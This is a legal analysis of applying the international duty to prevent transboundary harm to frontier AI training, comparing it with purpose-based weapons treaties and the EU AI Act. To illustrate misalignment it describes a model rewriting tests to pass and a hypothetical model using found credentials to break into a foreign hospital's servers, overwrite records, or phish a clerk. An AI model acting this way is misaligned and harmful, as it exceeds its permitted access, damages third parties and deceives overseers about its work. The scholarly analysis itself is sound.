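# The duty to prevent transboundary harm as an alternative to purpose-based AI bans

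## Why a ban defined by purpose can miss a misaligned AI system

Under international law, states have a duty to prevent transboundary harm, which is harm to people, property or the environment in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. Each state must take all appropriate measures to keep activities under its own jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm of this kind, or at least to minimise the risk. Lawyers also speak of the no-harm rule, which some treat as separate. The duty grew out of disputes over problems such as fumes and the use of rivers, and it applies regardless of an activity's purpose. A medicine factory and a fireworks factory are subject to it on the same terms if their waste crosses a border. Legal scholars have begun to ask what the duty requires of states where artificial intelligence is developed.

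Some of the best-known rules on dangerous technology are purpose-based bans, which prohibit making, holding or using a thing only when someone does so for a forbidden purpose. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons work this way, as do parts of the European Union's AI Act. Such bans deal well with deliberate misuse, but they are less effective against an AI system that does damage nobody intended, partly because of how developers make such systems.

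### Frontier training and misalignment

Frontier training is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models, including their testing and use inside the developer's organisation. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in huge quantities of text. The model then attempts tasks, such as repairing a program. A person or another piece of software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced high scores. The finished model can write software, operate computers and carry out long jobs with little supervision. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, and the developer learns what it will do largely by trying it out.

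Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. It can arise in training when what the grader measures differs from what the developer wanted. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program may instead rewrite the tests so that the program passes. That attempt may score as well as a real repair, in which case training strengthens the habit. Testing before release misses some of this behaviour, since it may appear only in situations that the testers did not think to set up.

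Scientists disagree about how bad the results could be. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also acknowledge that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability. The legal problem arises even in a much smaller accident.

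Suppose a company trains a general model in a country where this is lawful, and plans to sell it as an assistant for programming and office work. Its engineers set the model to run a long batch of software tests overnight, with instructions to stay on the company's own machines. Because those machines are slow, the model uses login details it finds in an old file to enter the servers of a hospital group in another country. It moves its work there and overwrites the hospitals' appointment records to make room. No engineer ordered or wanted this. In the law on cross-border harm, the company's country is called the state of origin and the hospitals' country is called the affected state.

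### Treaties, custom and European legislation

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman starts from the general position that international law prohibits a state's activities only if the state has consented to the prohibition. A state can consent through a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds the states that join it, or through customary international law, which binds states without a treaty because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. A state can avoid most treaties by not joining them, but custom is much harder to avoid, so a customary duty is attractive where the governments that matter are unlikely to sign a treaty.

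Few treaties address AI. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks. It is meant to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they find nothing in it aimed specifically at the extinction risk that some experts fear.

Treaties and customary international law primarily bind states. A private company's conduct does not normally count as its government's conduct, but Chesterman explains that the government can be responsible for its own failure to guard against harm it had a duty to prevent. The two weapons conventions also reach private laboratories indirectly, since each requires its member states to prohibit people on their territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do.

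The EU's AI Act is a third kind of instrument. It is legislation that binds companies directly and backs its bans with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Its list of forbidden practices shows how far lawmakers can move away from purpose when they write a ban.

### Purpose in the two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and has 187 member states, according to the United Nations disarmament office's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) The same article bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for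 hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It doesn't list forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop vaccines but not to make weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, also defines a weapon by its purpose. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes are industrial, agricultural, medical and other peaceful ones, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, sums it up as intent. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), also says the definition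 depends on the intent with which people made the items.

The drafters had good reasons to define chemical weapons by purpose. Chlorine purifies water and is used to make many products, but armies also used it as a weapon in the First World War. Banning the substance itself would have shut down a large part of the chemical industry. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a specialist's commentary on the treaty, adds that the negotiators wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had yet invented, which no list could do. So they made prohibition the default and exempted peaceful uses. As they intended, the ban applies very broadly to people who would use chemicals as poisons while restricting legitimate chemists very little.

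The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban does not cover accidents with chemicals held for peaceful purposes. In 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Even if the convention had existed then, the gas would not have counted as a chemical weapon, because the company held it to make pesticide. The drafters did consider unwanted hazards, and they dealt with one of them, dangerous by-products, through a quantity limit and inspections. A plant that produces one of the most tightly controlled chemicals as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work does not count as a weapons factory, provided that the by-product stays within 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

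Neither convention applies to software, but states could copy the formula into a treaty on AI and ban models of types and capabilities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. In the example, no person or state had a forbidden purpose. The company wanted to sell an office assistant, its engineers wanted their tests done by morning, and the state of origin wanted, at most, a thriving software industry. Treating the model's own ends as the forbidden purpose would also fail, because current law does not recognise a model as a party that can owe or break obligations, and because the model was finishing the job it had been given. The problem was the means it used, which a ban on hostile ends does not cover.

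### Aim, effect and use in Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act is a harder test for the argument, because only some of its prohibitions depend on purpose. The guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* counts ten prohibitions. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law nicknamed the Digital Omnibus, added the other two, which concern sexual imagery and apply from 2 December 2026. The table sorts the ten by what triggers each, but only roughly, because several mix aim with use.

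| Practice | What the ban turns on | Could it catch behaviour that nobody intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception; exploiting age, disability or hardship | Aim or effect, together with actual or likely significant harm | Yes, if the system sways people and the harm is serious |
| Intimate imagery without consent; child sexual abuse material | For the provider, aim or a foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards; for the deployer, aim | Yes for the provider, no for the deployer |
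| Social scoring | Use of scores, and the unfair treatment that follows | In part: the treatment need not be the aim, but someone must be scoring people |
| Predicting crime from profiling alone; untargeted scraping of faces; reading emotions at work or school; inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Use, method or setting | Rarely, since someone must normally put the system to that use |
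| Live biometric identification in public | Use for law enforcement | No |

(A provider, in the Act's terms, develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses it.)

The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering misalignment. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The word "effect" extends the ban beyond deliberate manipulation. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, warns clients that some of the bans can apply whatever the provider or deployer intended or knew, so long as the system has the forbidden effect. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists chatbots that promote self-harm to their users as an example of a banned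 system in *Prohibited practices*. Hardly any company would build such a chatbot on purpose, and it is about as clear a case of misaligned behaviour as a consumer product offers.

Some bans can therefore reach a misaligned system. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques might even reach a variant of the example. Suppose the model had found no login details and had instead written to a clerk at the hospitals, posing as the clerk's own technical department, to get a password. It would have deceived a person into a decision with harmful results. The company would reply that the ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques and that nobody at the company had any such purpose. No authority had settled the point by early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that regulators had not yet announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

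In the original example, though, the model deceived nobody. It used a password from a file and damaged some records, and none of the ten practices describes that. The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that the conditions of each ban are cumulative, so a practice that meets only some of them is not covered. The gap comes as much from the bans' subject matter as from their focus on purpose. Article 5 protects people from manipulation, surveillance, abuse and unfair judgement by machines, and its drafters were not writing about models that break into computers.

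Article 5 also applies only when someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Training itself is none of these, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, so a good deal of frontier training takes place before Article 5 can apply. The Act counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service, but only if that use is for the system's "intended purpose", so this test also depends on purpose.

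Druzin and colleagues go further and write that the Act as a whole does not address the risk of a system escaping human control, apart from requiring that people be able to shut down certain systems. This is accurate for Article 5 but too strong for the rest of the Act. A separate chapter requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the preamble mentions unintended problems of control among the risks that deserve attention. But these provisions are duties to manage risk rather than bans, and are closer to the duty of prevention than to Article 5.

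### Can "purpose" stretch far enough?

A defender of purpose-based bans can reply that courts and inspectors must always infer purpose from conduct, and that they could infer it from reckless conduct too. On this view, a company that gives a powerful model internet access, knowing that the model may break into other people's systems, has accepted that result and should be held responsible as if it had intended it.

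The weapons conventions lend some support to this inference. The clause on types and quantities exists so that a government cannot store tonnes of nerve agent and call it research, since no laboratory needs that much. But the inference works only where peaceful and hostile purposes require very different amounts, and with general AI models they do not. The model entered the hospitals' servers using largely the same skills that customers would have paid for: reading unfamiliar systems, finding what is needed, and getting past obstacles. An inspector who examined the company's model would have found a capable product with a commercial justification for all of its capabilities.

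Treating recklessness as a form of purpose, unlike inferring purpose, changes the rule. In criminal law, someone who acts with the purpose of causing harm wants that harm, while a reckless person takes an unjustified risk of it and may hope that nothing happens. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped, probably through leaking drains, from the Pirbright laboratory site in England, where staff kept it for research and vaccine production. If careless handling amounted to a forbidden purpose, an escape like that could violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and any laboratory with faulty drains would have reason to fear a charge of biological warfare. The drafters chose purpose to protect peaceful science from such charges. The broader rule would also miss the company in the example if earlier tests had shown nothing wrong, because recklessness requires disregarding a known risk.

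A better version of the reply keeps the purpose test and adds a second trigger, as the European Union did in the Digital Omnibus. Under its new bans on sexual imagery, a provider is liable if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. It is also liable if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes that a provider can therefore violate the ban through an outcome it did not design for.

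An eleventh ban in the same words, on AI systems that break into computers, would be hard to apply to the overnight accident. Given what it had trained the model to do, the company could hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable in general. It would be harder to establish that the break-in was reproducible. An image generator without safeguards produces the forbidden picture whenever a user asks for it, but a misaligned action may depend on a slow machine, an old file and a particular turn in a long chain of steps. The company might run the same job a thousand times without seeing it again. The preamble to the Omnibus treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Even the best methods for preventing misalignment are imperfect, so a company could adopt all known measures and still be unable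 to show that they work.

The ban has two further limits. A deployer is liable only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the preamble explicitly excludes accidental generation. By analogy, the company that was merely using its own model overnight would not be liable as a deployer. According to the preamble, the ban also should not stop providers from developing the technical capability, so training again falls outside it.

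Still, lawmakers who stop defining a ban by purpose need another test. In the Omnibus, they chose the questions that a duty of care raises: whether the provider could have foreseen the outcome, and whether it took adequate steps to prevent it.

### From purpose to risk

The duty of prevention applies those questions to states. According to Chesterman, when an AI system threatens harm across borders and no treaty applies, a state must exercise due diligence to prevent the harm and give notice if it occurs. The examples range from an AI system that pollutes a river to a general AI capable of seizing military assets. Due diligence is the standard of care by which lawyers judge the state's conduct, and it requires proper effort but does not guarantee that no harm occurs. Chesterman also wants global "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable AI, and an uncontainable system could cross such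 a line whatever its makers intended. Bans of that sort, based on capability or computing power, avoid the problem with purpose but have other problems.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law, set out the duty in draft articles in 2001. The articles cover activities that international law does not otherwise prohibit, so the duty applies even when an activity has an innocent commercial aim. In the example, the affected state would ask what risk training and using such a model created for people abroad, what the state of origin knew or should have known about that risk, and what it had required the company to do. The affected state would not need to show that the company, its engineers or its government intended to harm the hospitals. If the state of origin had taken proper care, it would not have breached the duty, even though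 the hospitals had lost their records.

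## How the duty to prevent cross-border harm developed

Arbitrators, judges and diplomats developed the duty of prevention over about eighty years, beginning with a dispute over damaged crops and trees. It is a customary rule, not one created by treaty. Lawyers who want to apply it to a new technology have to argue from those older cases, so it matters what the cases decided and how far the decisions depended on their particular facts.

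### The smelter at Trail

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, heated ore to extract lead and zinc. It stood in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the United States border. Sulphur in the ore went up the smelter's chimneys as sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures plants. The Canadian company that owned the smelter kept enlarging it, and by 1930 it was releasing about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. Some of the gas drifted down the valley into the farms and forests of Washington State.

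*Trail Smelter Arbitration* (Hostie, Warren and Greenshields, 1941), the award that finally settled the case, dates the first formal complaint to 1926, from J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border. The company investigated, concluded that it was causing damage, and paid a number of farmers. In 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the payments stopped. By then the US government had complained to Canada. The two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, which they had created under a 1909 treaty to deal with problems along the border. In 1931 the commission put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000 and recommended that the company build units to turn its sulphur into sulphuric acid. Emissions fell by two-thirds in two years, partly because business was bad, but in 1933 the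 US government complained that the damage was continuing.

The governments then chose arbitration, in which states submit a dispute to judges they choose and agree in advance to accept the result. Their agreement of April 1935, reproduced in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), required Canada to pay the $350,000 for the earlier damage. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington State since January 1932 and, if so, what should be paid for it. The tribunal also had to decide whether the smelter should be required to refrain from causing damage in future, what measures it should adopt, and what compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to these two questions.

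The arbitrators toured the valley in July 1937 and gave their first decision in April 1938. They awarded $78,000 for damage up to October 1937, $62,000 of it for farmland and other open land and $16,000 for timber. They rejected claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport for lack of proof. They also rejected a claim for shops whose customers had become poorer, which they considered too indirect a loss. The United States had claimed the cost of its investigations as damages for a violation of its sovereignty, and they refused that too. In their second decision, in March 1941, they found no further damage between October 1937 and October 1940. Canada therefore owed a total of $428,000 before interest, more than four-fifths of which the two governments had agreed between themselves.

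Lawyers still cite the tribunal's statement in its 1941 decision that, under international law, "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory, or to people or property there. The tribunal limited this rule to cases of serious consequence with "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The words "permit the use" extend the rule to private industry. Canada did not own the smelter, but the tribunal held it responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and told the government to see that the company complied.

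### An operating regime instead of a ban

The tribunal chose not to close the smelter. It interpreted the agreement as a request for a solution that would keep the plant running under restrictions, and appointed two scientists to find out which restrictions would work. For three growing seasons, their team tracked the gas with balloons, aeroplanes and automatic recorders. They found that smoke could spread in a layer high above the valley floor in the calm early morning air, then sink to the ground when the rising sun disturbed the air.

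The final regime, based on those findings, set an hourly limit on sulphur that varied with the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. Around sunrise, with still air and an unfavourable wind, the limit was zero, and in the best conditions it was 11 tons an hour. The company had to cut back further in rain or snow, or when a recorder six miles below the smelter measured too much gas. Both governments could send investigators into the plant. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if they disagreed, a panel of scientists would decide. The rules needed their first correction within two months, when the tribunal's scientists noticed that the limit of zero, read literally, would often shut the whole smelter. The arbitrators confirmed that it applied only to the plants that roasted the ore.

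In one respect the tribunal was stricter than later law, which requires only proper care. It decided that compensation would be due for any future damage, even if the smelter had followed every rule, provided that the two governments arranged how to handle claims.

The smelter regime might be more useful to a regulator of frontier AI than the tribunal's famous sentence, because it let a dangerous activity continue under limits that were revised as measurements and knowledge improved. But it depended on instruments that measured the harmful substance itself, often before it reached the crops. Regulators can count the computing power used in a training run, but that is more like weighing the ore that enters the smelter. No instrument reliably measures how misaligned the resulting model is. The arbitrators also had evidence of harm to work from, because the smelter had already caused more than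 a decade of visible damage.

### Two weaknesses of the precedent

Canada had accepted liability before the arbitrators met. It had agreed to pay for damage done before 1932, and the tribunal noted in 1938 that Canada "has assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the smelter's damage. The arbitrators therefore never had to rule against a government that denied responsibility for a private company's fumes. In 1941 they added that Canada would have had to control the smelter even without the agreement, which gives the award some weight beyond its own facts. But they also noted that Canada had not questioned the general principle, and a government accused over an AI system would probably dispute it strongly.

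The arbitrators also had very little international law to go on, since they knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. The agreement required them to apply American law alongside international law, so they turned to the Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between US states. In one, Georgia had complained about copper smelters across its border in Tennessee, and the Court thought it fair for Georgia to demand that the smelters not pollute its air on a great scale. The tribunal reasoned that such decisions were a sound guide wherever international law had no contrary rule.

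One objection to that reasoning is that the states of the Union share a constitution and a court whose orders they must obey, while independent countries have neither. The American cases were also less favourable to victims than the tribunal's famous sentence suggests. Missouri lost a case against Illinois over sewage in the Mississippi, partly because Missouri was discharging its own sewage into the river. New York lost one against New Jersey because the experts disagreed about whether the harm would occur. The tribunal's two conditions, serious harm and clear proof, come from these cases. A country that feared harm from a foreign AI model but had only disputed forecasts as evidence would be in much the same position as New York.

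The arbitrators mentioned one case from outside America, in which the Swiss canton of Soleure sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. Switzerland's federal court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Argovia had improved the range, although some risk would remain. Soleure wanted all danger removed, but the court thought this went too far because the area was flat and only mountain valleys had perfectly safe ranges. It held that Soleure could demand only the precautions that a range in the interior of a canton would need. Soleure's complaint about risk alone therefore won it better precautions but not a permanent ban.

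### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The first case before the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, concerned a very different danger, naval mines. On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed through Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Minesweepers had cleared the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* hit another while towing it. The explosions killed 45 sailors and wounded 42, according to the Institute for International Law and Justice's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016).

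In April 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, for mine explosions in the Corfu Channel (*Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949). The judges reasoned that Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned no one. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had done it with Albania's connivance, but the judges found the evidence too weak for so grave a charge.

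How the Court reached that conclusion has been almost as influential as the conclusion itself. The presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or oblige it to prove its innocence. But a state controls its own territory and can keep others from collecting evidence there, so the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, especially where a series of linked facts led to a single conclusion. Albania had been watching its coast closely. It had protested about the passage of the British fleet but not about the laying of mines, and a normal lookout on the shore would have seen the mines being laid.

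Once Albania knew of the mines, it had to notify shipping and warn the approaching vessels. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, it had time to do so, because two hours passed between a lookout's report of the ships and the first explosion. The Court based this obligation on three general principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The third principle appeals to lawyers who want a rule for harm done by computer, because it is general and does not mention fumes, rivers or the environment.

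The *Corfu Channel* duty would fit some AI accidents much better than others. It would fit well if officials in the state of origin had learned at midnight that the company's model was breaking into the hospitals' servers, and had not warned the hospitals even though they had time. But in the accident as first described, nobody knew until morning, and the affected state would struggle to prove otherwise by inference. A ship laying mines could be seen from the Albanian shore, but a training run takes place inside a locked building, so a government with no inspectors and no reporting rules can plausibly claim to have known nothing. A duty that depends on knowledge gives such a government little reason to find out. The later law of prevention addresses this weakness by requiring states to have risks assessed before an activity begins.

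### From Stockholm to the nuclear weapons opinion

In 1972, governments met in Stockholm for the first large United Nations conference on the environment. Principle 21 of their declaration recognises each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources. It also makes states responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The declaration was not a treaty and was not legally binding by itself. Twenty years later, governments repeated the principle almost word for word in Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, adding that states may also follow their own development policies.

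Principle 21 broadened the *Trail Smelter* rule from activities that produce fumes to any activity. It also applies to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control outside its territory, such as those on ships under its flag, and it protects areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. But it covers only damage to the environment, whereas *Trail Smelter* covered injury to people and property, and *Corfu Channel* covered violations of other states' rights in general. Much of the later case law uses Principle 21's environmental wording, which makes the duty awkward to apply to software.

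The International Court of Justice endorsed the principle in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states as a judgment does, although lawyers treat it as weighty evidence of the law. Some governments argued that the environmental damage alone would make using nuclear weapons unlawful. The judges did not accept that environmental treaties ruled out their use, but they declared that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. They wrote that this obligation "is now part of the corpus of international law relating to the ...".

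The judges said this in a single sentence, without surveying what states actually did. That is open to a reasonable objection, since custom is supposed to grow out of state practice and governments have often let their industries pollute neighbouring countries. The objection has become harder to maintain in court, because since 1996 the International Court of Justice has also applied the duty in binding judgments, including a 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

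### How the International Law Commission divided the subject

While the courts were deciding individual cases, the International Law Commission (ILC) was trying to write the rules down. Since 1955 it had been working on state responsibility, the law on what follows when a state breaks an obligation. This work did not cover harm caused without a breach, which nuclear power and space flight were making more likely. A state that ignores warnings about a reactor has neglected its duty if the reactor contaminates its neighbour. The same contamination could happen even if the state took every reasonable precaution, in which case it may have broken no rule.

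The Commission responded in 1978 by setting up a separate project on "international liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law". Pemmaraju (2023), the project's last special rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts on a topic), describes what followed in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The first special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted the project to help states regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition". He conceded that states acted in such varied ways that some people saw no rule in what they did. But he thought all of it reflected the idea that a state owes other states a duty to contain dangers that arise in its territory.

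The Commission took another 23 years from there to finish a text on prevention. One dispute was over whether other states could bring a claim against a state merely for neglecting its precautions. Quentin-Baxter had proposed a sentence saying they could not. His successor, Julio Barboza, removed it, but he also thought an affected state could seek redress only after harm had occurred. Barboza also considered making the state of origin pay for harm even if it had not been careless. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful, so it made no sense to treat the state as a wrongdoer.

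After the Bhopal disaster, developing countries pointed out that a government may neither control nor understand a plant that a foreign multinational runs on its soil. In 1989 Barboza proposed that a state should answer only for activities it knew about or had the means to know about. A later draft presumed that the state had this knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the developing countries. The same problem would arise if a foreign company trained AI models in a data centre in another country. The host government would have issued a building permit and would supply the electricity, but it may have no official who could judge whether a model is dangerous.

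The Commission eventually got past these disputes by dividing the project again. In 1992 it separated prevention from compensation, and in 1997 it decided to finish prevention first. In 2001 it completed 19 draft articles on prevention, with a preamble, in the form of a treaty that states could sign. The articles provide for a general duty of prevention, prior authorisation, risk assessment, and notice to and consultation with the states likely to be affected. Principles on compensation followed in 2006.

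The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit, but a state can still act unlawfully in how it handles those activities. The Commission explains that an affected state can demand precautions even though the activity is permitted. If the state of origin fails to take them, it may be responsible under the ordinary law of state responsibility, but the activity does not become prohibited and the affected state cannot veto it.

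On this model, training a frontier AI system would remain lawful, but a government could break the law by failing to supervise the training properly. The duty of prevention can therefore work without any agreement to ban or limit AI, which is a large part of its appeal. Because training would remain lawful, the duty offers much less to people who think some training runs should not happen at all.

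### What became of the 2001 articles

The Commission recommended that the General Assembly turn the draft articles into a treaty. The Assembly only "took note" of them, in Pemmaraju's words, and in 2007 commended them to governments' attention without deciding on a treaty. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on the articles, and states have still not concluded one. The articles therefore bind states only where they express customary law.

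Pemmaraju thinks court decisions have confirmed the most important parts of the articles as customary law. These are the duty of due diligence, with care in proportion to the risk; the requirement of prior authorisation based on an assessment of the cross-border risk; and the duty to cooperate, which includes informing, consulting and negotiating in good faith with the states likely to be affected. He helped to write the articles and can hardly be neutral about their success, but he relies on actual court decisions, including the pulp mills judgment and a 2015 judgment on two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

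The provisions for implementing these duties have weaker support. Article 19, for example, lets one party to a dispute insist on an impartial fact-finding commission if the two sides cannot settle the matter within six months. It was a compromise, because many ILC members opposed any compulsory dispute settlement, and Pemmaraju does not include it among the parts that have become custom. A government worried about a neighbour's AI laboratory could therefore invoke the customary duties, but it could not use Article 19 to force an independent investigation of the laboratory's work.

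### The climate opinion of July 2025

By 2023 the main uncertainty was whether the duty applied beyond cases like the original ones, which had one source and one identifiable victim. Pemmaraju wrote that year that the draft articles did not fit climate change, because nobody can trace the harm to a particular source, and that such problems needed separate treatment. The General Assembly had just asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have concerning the climate. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), only four of the Court's earlier advisory opinions had been unanimous.

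Some governments argued to the Court, much as Pemmaraju had, that the duty covered direct harm from one state to another, while climate change was a cumulative and global process. The judges disagreed, holding in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) that the customary duty, by then broader than the Commission's text, also applies to environmental problems of global scale, including climate change. They relied on the sentence in the nuclear weapons opinion that mentioned areas beyond national control.

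The duty applied even though the causes were diffuse. The Court observed that all states contribute to the risk, though to very different degrees, and that all of them suffer from the combined effects. This reasoning could help with AI, where responsibility may also be spread across borders. For example, a developer in one country may train a model in a second country's data centres and sell it to a firm in a third. But the comparison is limited, because scientists can measure the total amount of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and roughly know each country's share, while there is no comparable way to add up the three countries' contributions to an AI accident.

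The Court adopted due diligence as the standard of care, which obliges a state to "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent harm so far as possible. What this requires normally depends on each state's circumstances, but the Court thought it could set a general standard for the climate, which it called "stringent". States must show heightened vigilance, which includes enforcing their rules as well as adopting them.

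The Court's reasons for requiring a high level of care over climate change do not transfer easily to AI. It considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established", drawing on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it regarded as the best available science. It also described the risk as universal and urgent. Some people might describe the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI as universal and urgent too, but it is not indisputable, because scientists still disagree about how likely it is. A court might still demand a high level of care from states where companies train frontier models, but it would need other grounds, such as the scale of the possible harm.

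The opinion also helps to settle whether due diligence is an obligation in itself. The General Assembly's question had listed "the duty of due diligence" next to the principle of preventing significant environmental harm, as if the two were separate obligations. The Court instead named two customary duties as directly relevant, to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it, and used due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has fulfilled the duty of prevention. On this approach, due diligence is not a free-standing obligation, so a state complaining that another government has been careless about AI has to identify a duty that required care. The ILC is now studying due diligence as a topic of its own.

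That is an obstacle for the hospitals in the overnight accident, because the duty in the climate opinion protects the environment, and appointment records are not part of the environment in any ordinary sense. The 2001 articles are more promising here because they define harm to include harm to people and property. But they cover only the risk of harm through an activity's "physical consequences".

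## Which activities the duty covers, and whether AI training is one

Article 1 of the 2001 articles, whose terms are defined in Article 2, limits them to activities that international law does not prohibit and that take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The activity must also carry a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through its physical consequences. Frontier training is lawful and always takes place under some state's jurisdiction or control, although it can be hard to say which state the duty falls on. Whether training is risky enough depends on how one weighs a small chance of an enormous loss. The requirement of physical consequences is the most likely to defeat a claim about misaligned software.

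The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities but decided against it. Its members thought a list would be incomplete and that new technology would soon make it out of date. They also thought that, outside a few fields such as nuclear power and space flight, risk depends mainly on the particular application, the setting and how people operate the technology. The Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) notes that some members were open to a list but wanted technical experts to write it at a treaty conference. The fact that the articles don't mention AI therefore doesn't show whether they cover it. The Commission's reasoning applies well to AI, since the same data centre can train both a weather model and a model capable of breaking into servers.

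### Lawful activities, whatever their purpose

No treaty or customary rule prohibits frontier training as such, so the articles cover it as a lawful activity, whatever its purpose. If states agreed to ban some kinds of training, a forbidden run would no longer be lawful between them, and on a literal reading the articles would stop applying to it. An affected state would lose little, since it could complain that the run broke the ban. A dispute over whether the ban covered a particular run would be harder, but the International Law Commission left some room for it, because a state that relies on the articles may still argue later that the activity is prohibited. A draft commentary of 1 June 2001 (International Law Commission, 2001) went further and let an affected state demand precautions whether or not the activity was prohibited, but the final version mentions only activities that are not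 prohibited.

### Which state must answer for an AI system

Under Article 2, the state of origin is the one in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activities "are planned or are carried out". The International Law Commission gives territory the most weight. A state has jurisdiction over activities on its soil, and its claim prevails if other states also claim jurisdiction. "Jurisdiction" also covers activities elsewhere that international law allows a state to regulate, such as those on ships under its flag. "Control" covers states that hold power without legal title. The Commission's example is South Africa, which continued to administer Namibia illegally. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa still owed duties to other states, because liability rests on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title".

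A frontier model may have several states of origin, including any country where someone runs a copy, whereas a chemical plant normally has one. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, lists attribution of responsibility among the questions about cross-border AI harm that scholars have not properly worked out. The 2001 articles settle some of the attribution question.

The country with the data centre is the easiest to identify, because the training takes place on its territory. Its government may not understand the model, however. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a state can exercise due diligence in practice only if it has power over the source of the risk and is aware of the risk or anticipates it. The Commission makes an exception for foreign ships passing a coastal state, holding the flag state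 responsible instead, because the law of the sea limits what the coastal state may do to them. No similar rule stops a government from inspecting a data centre on its own soil.

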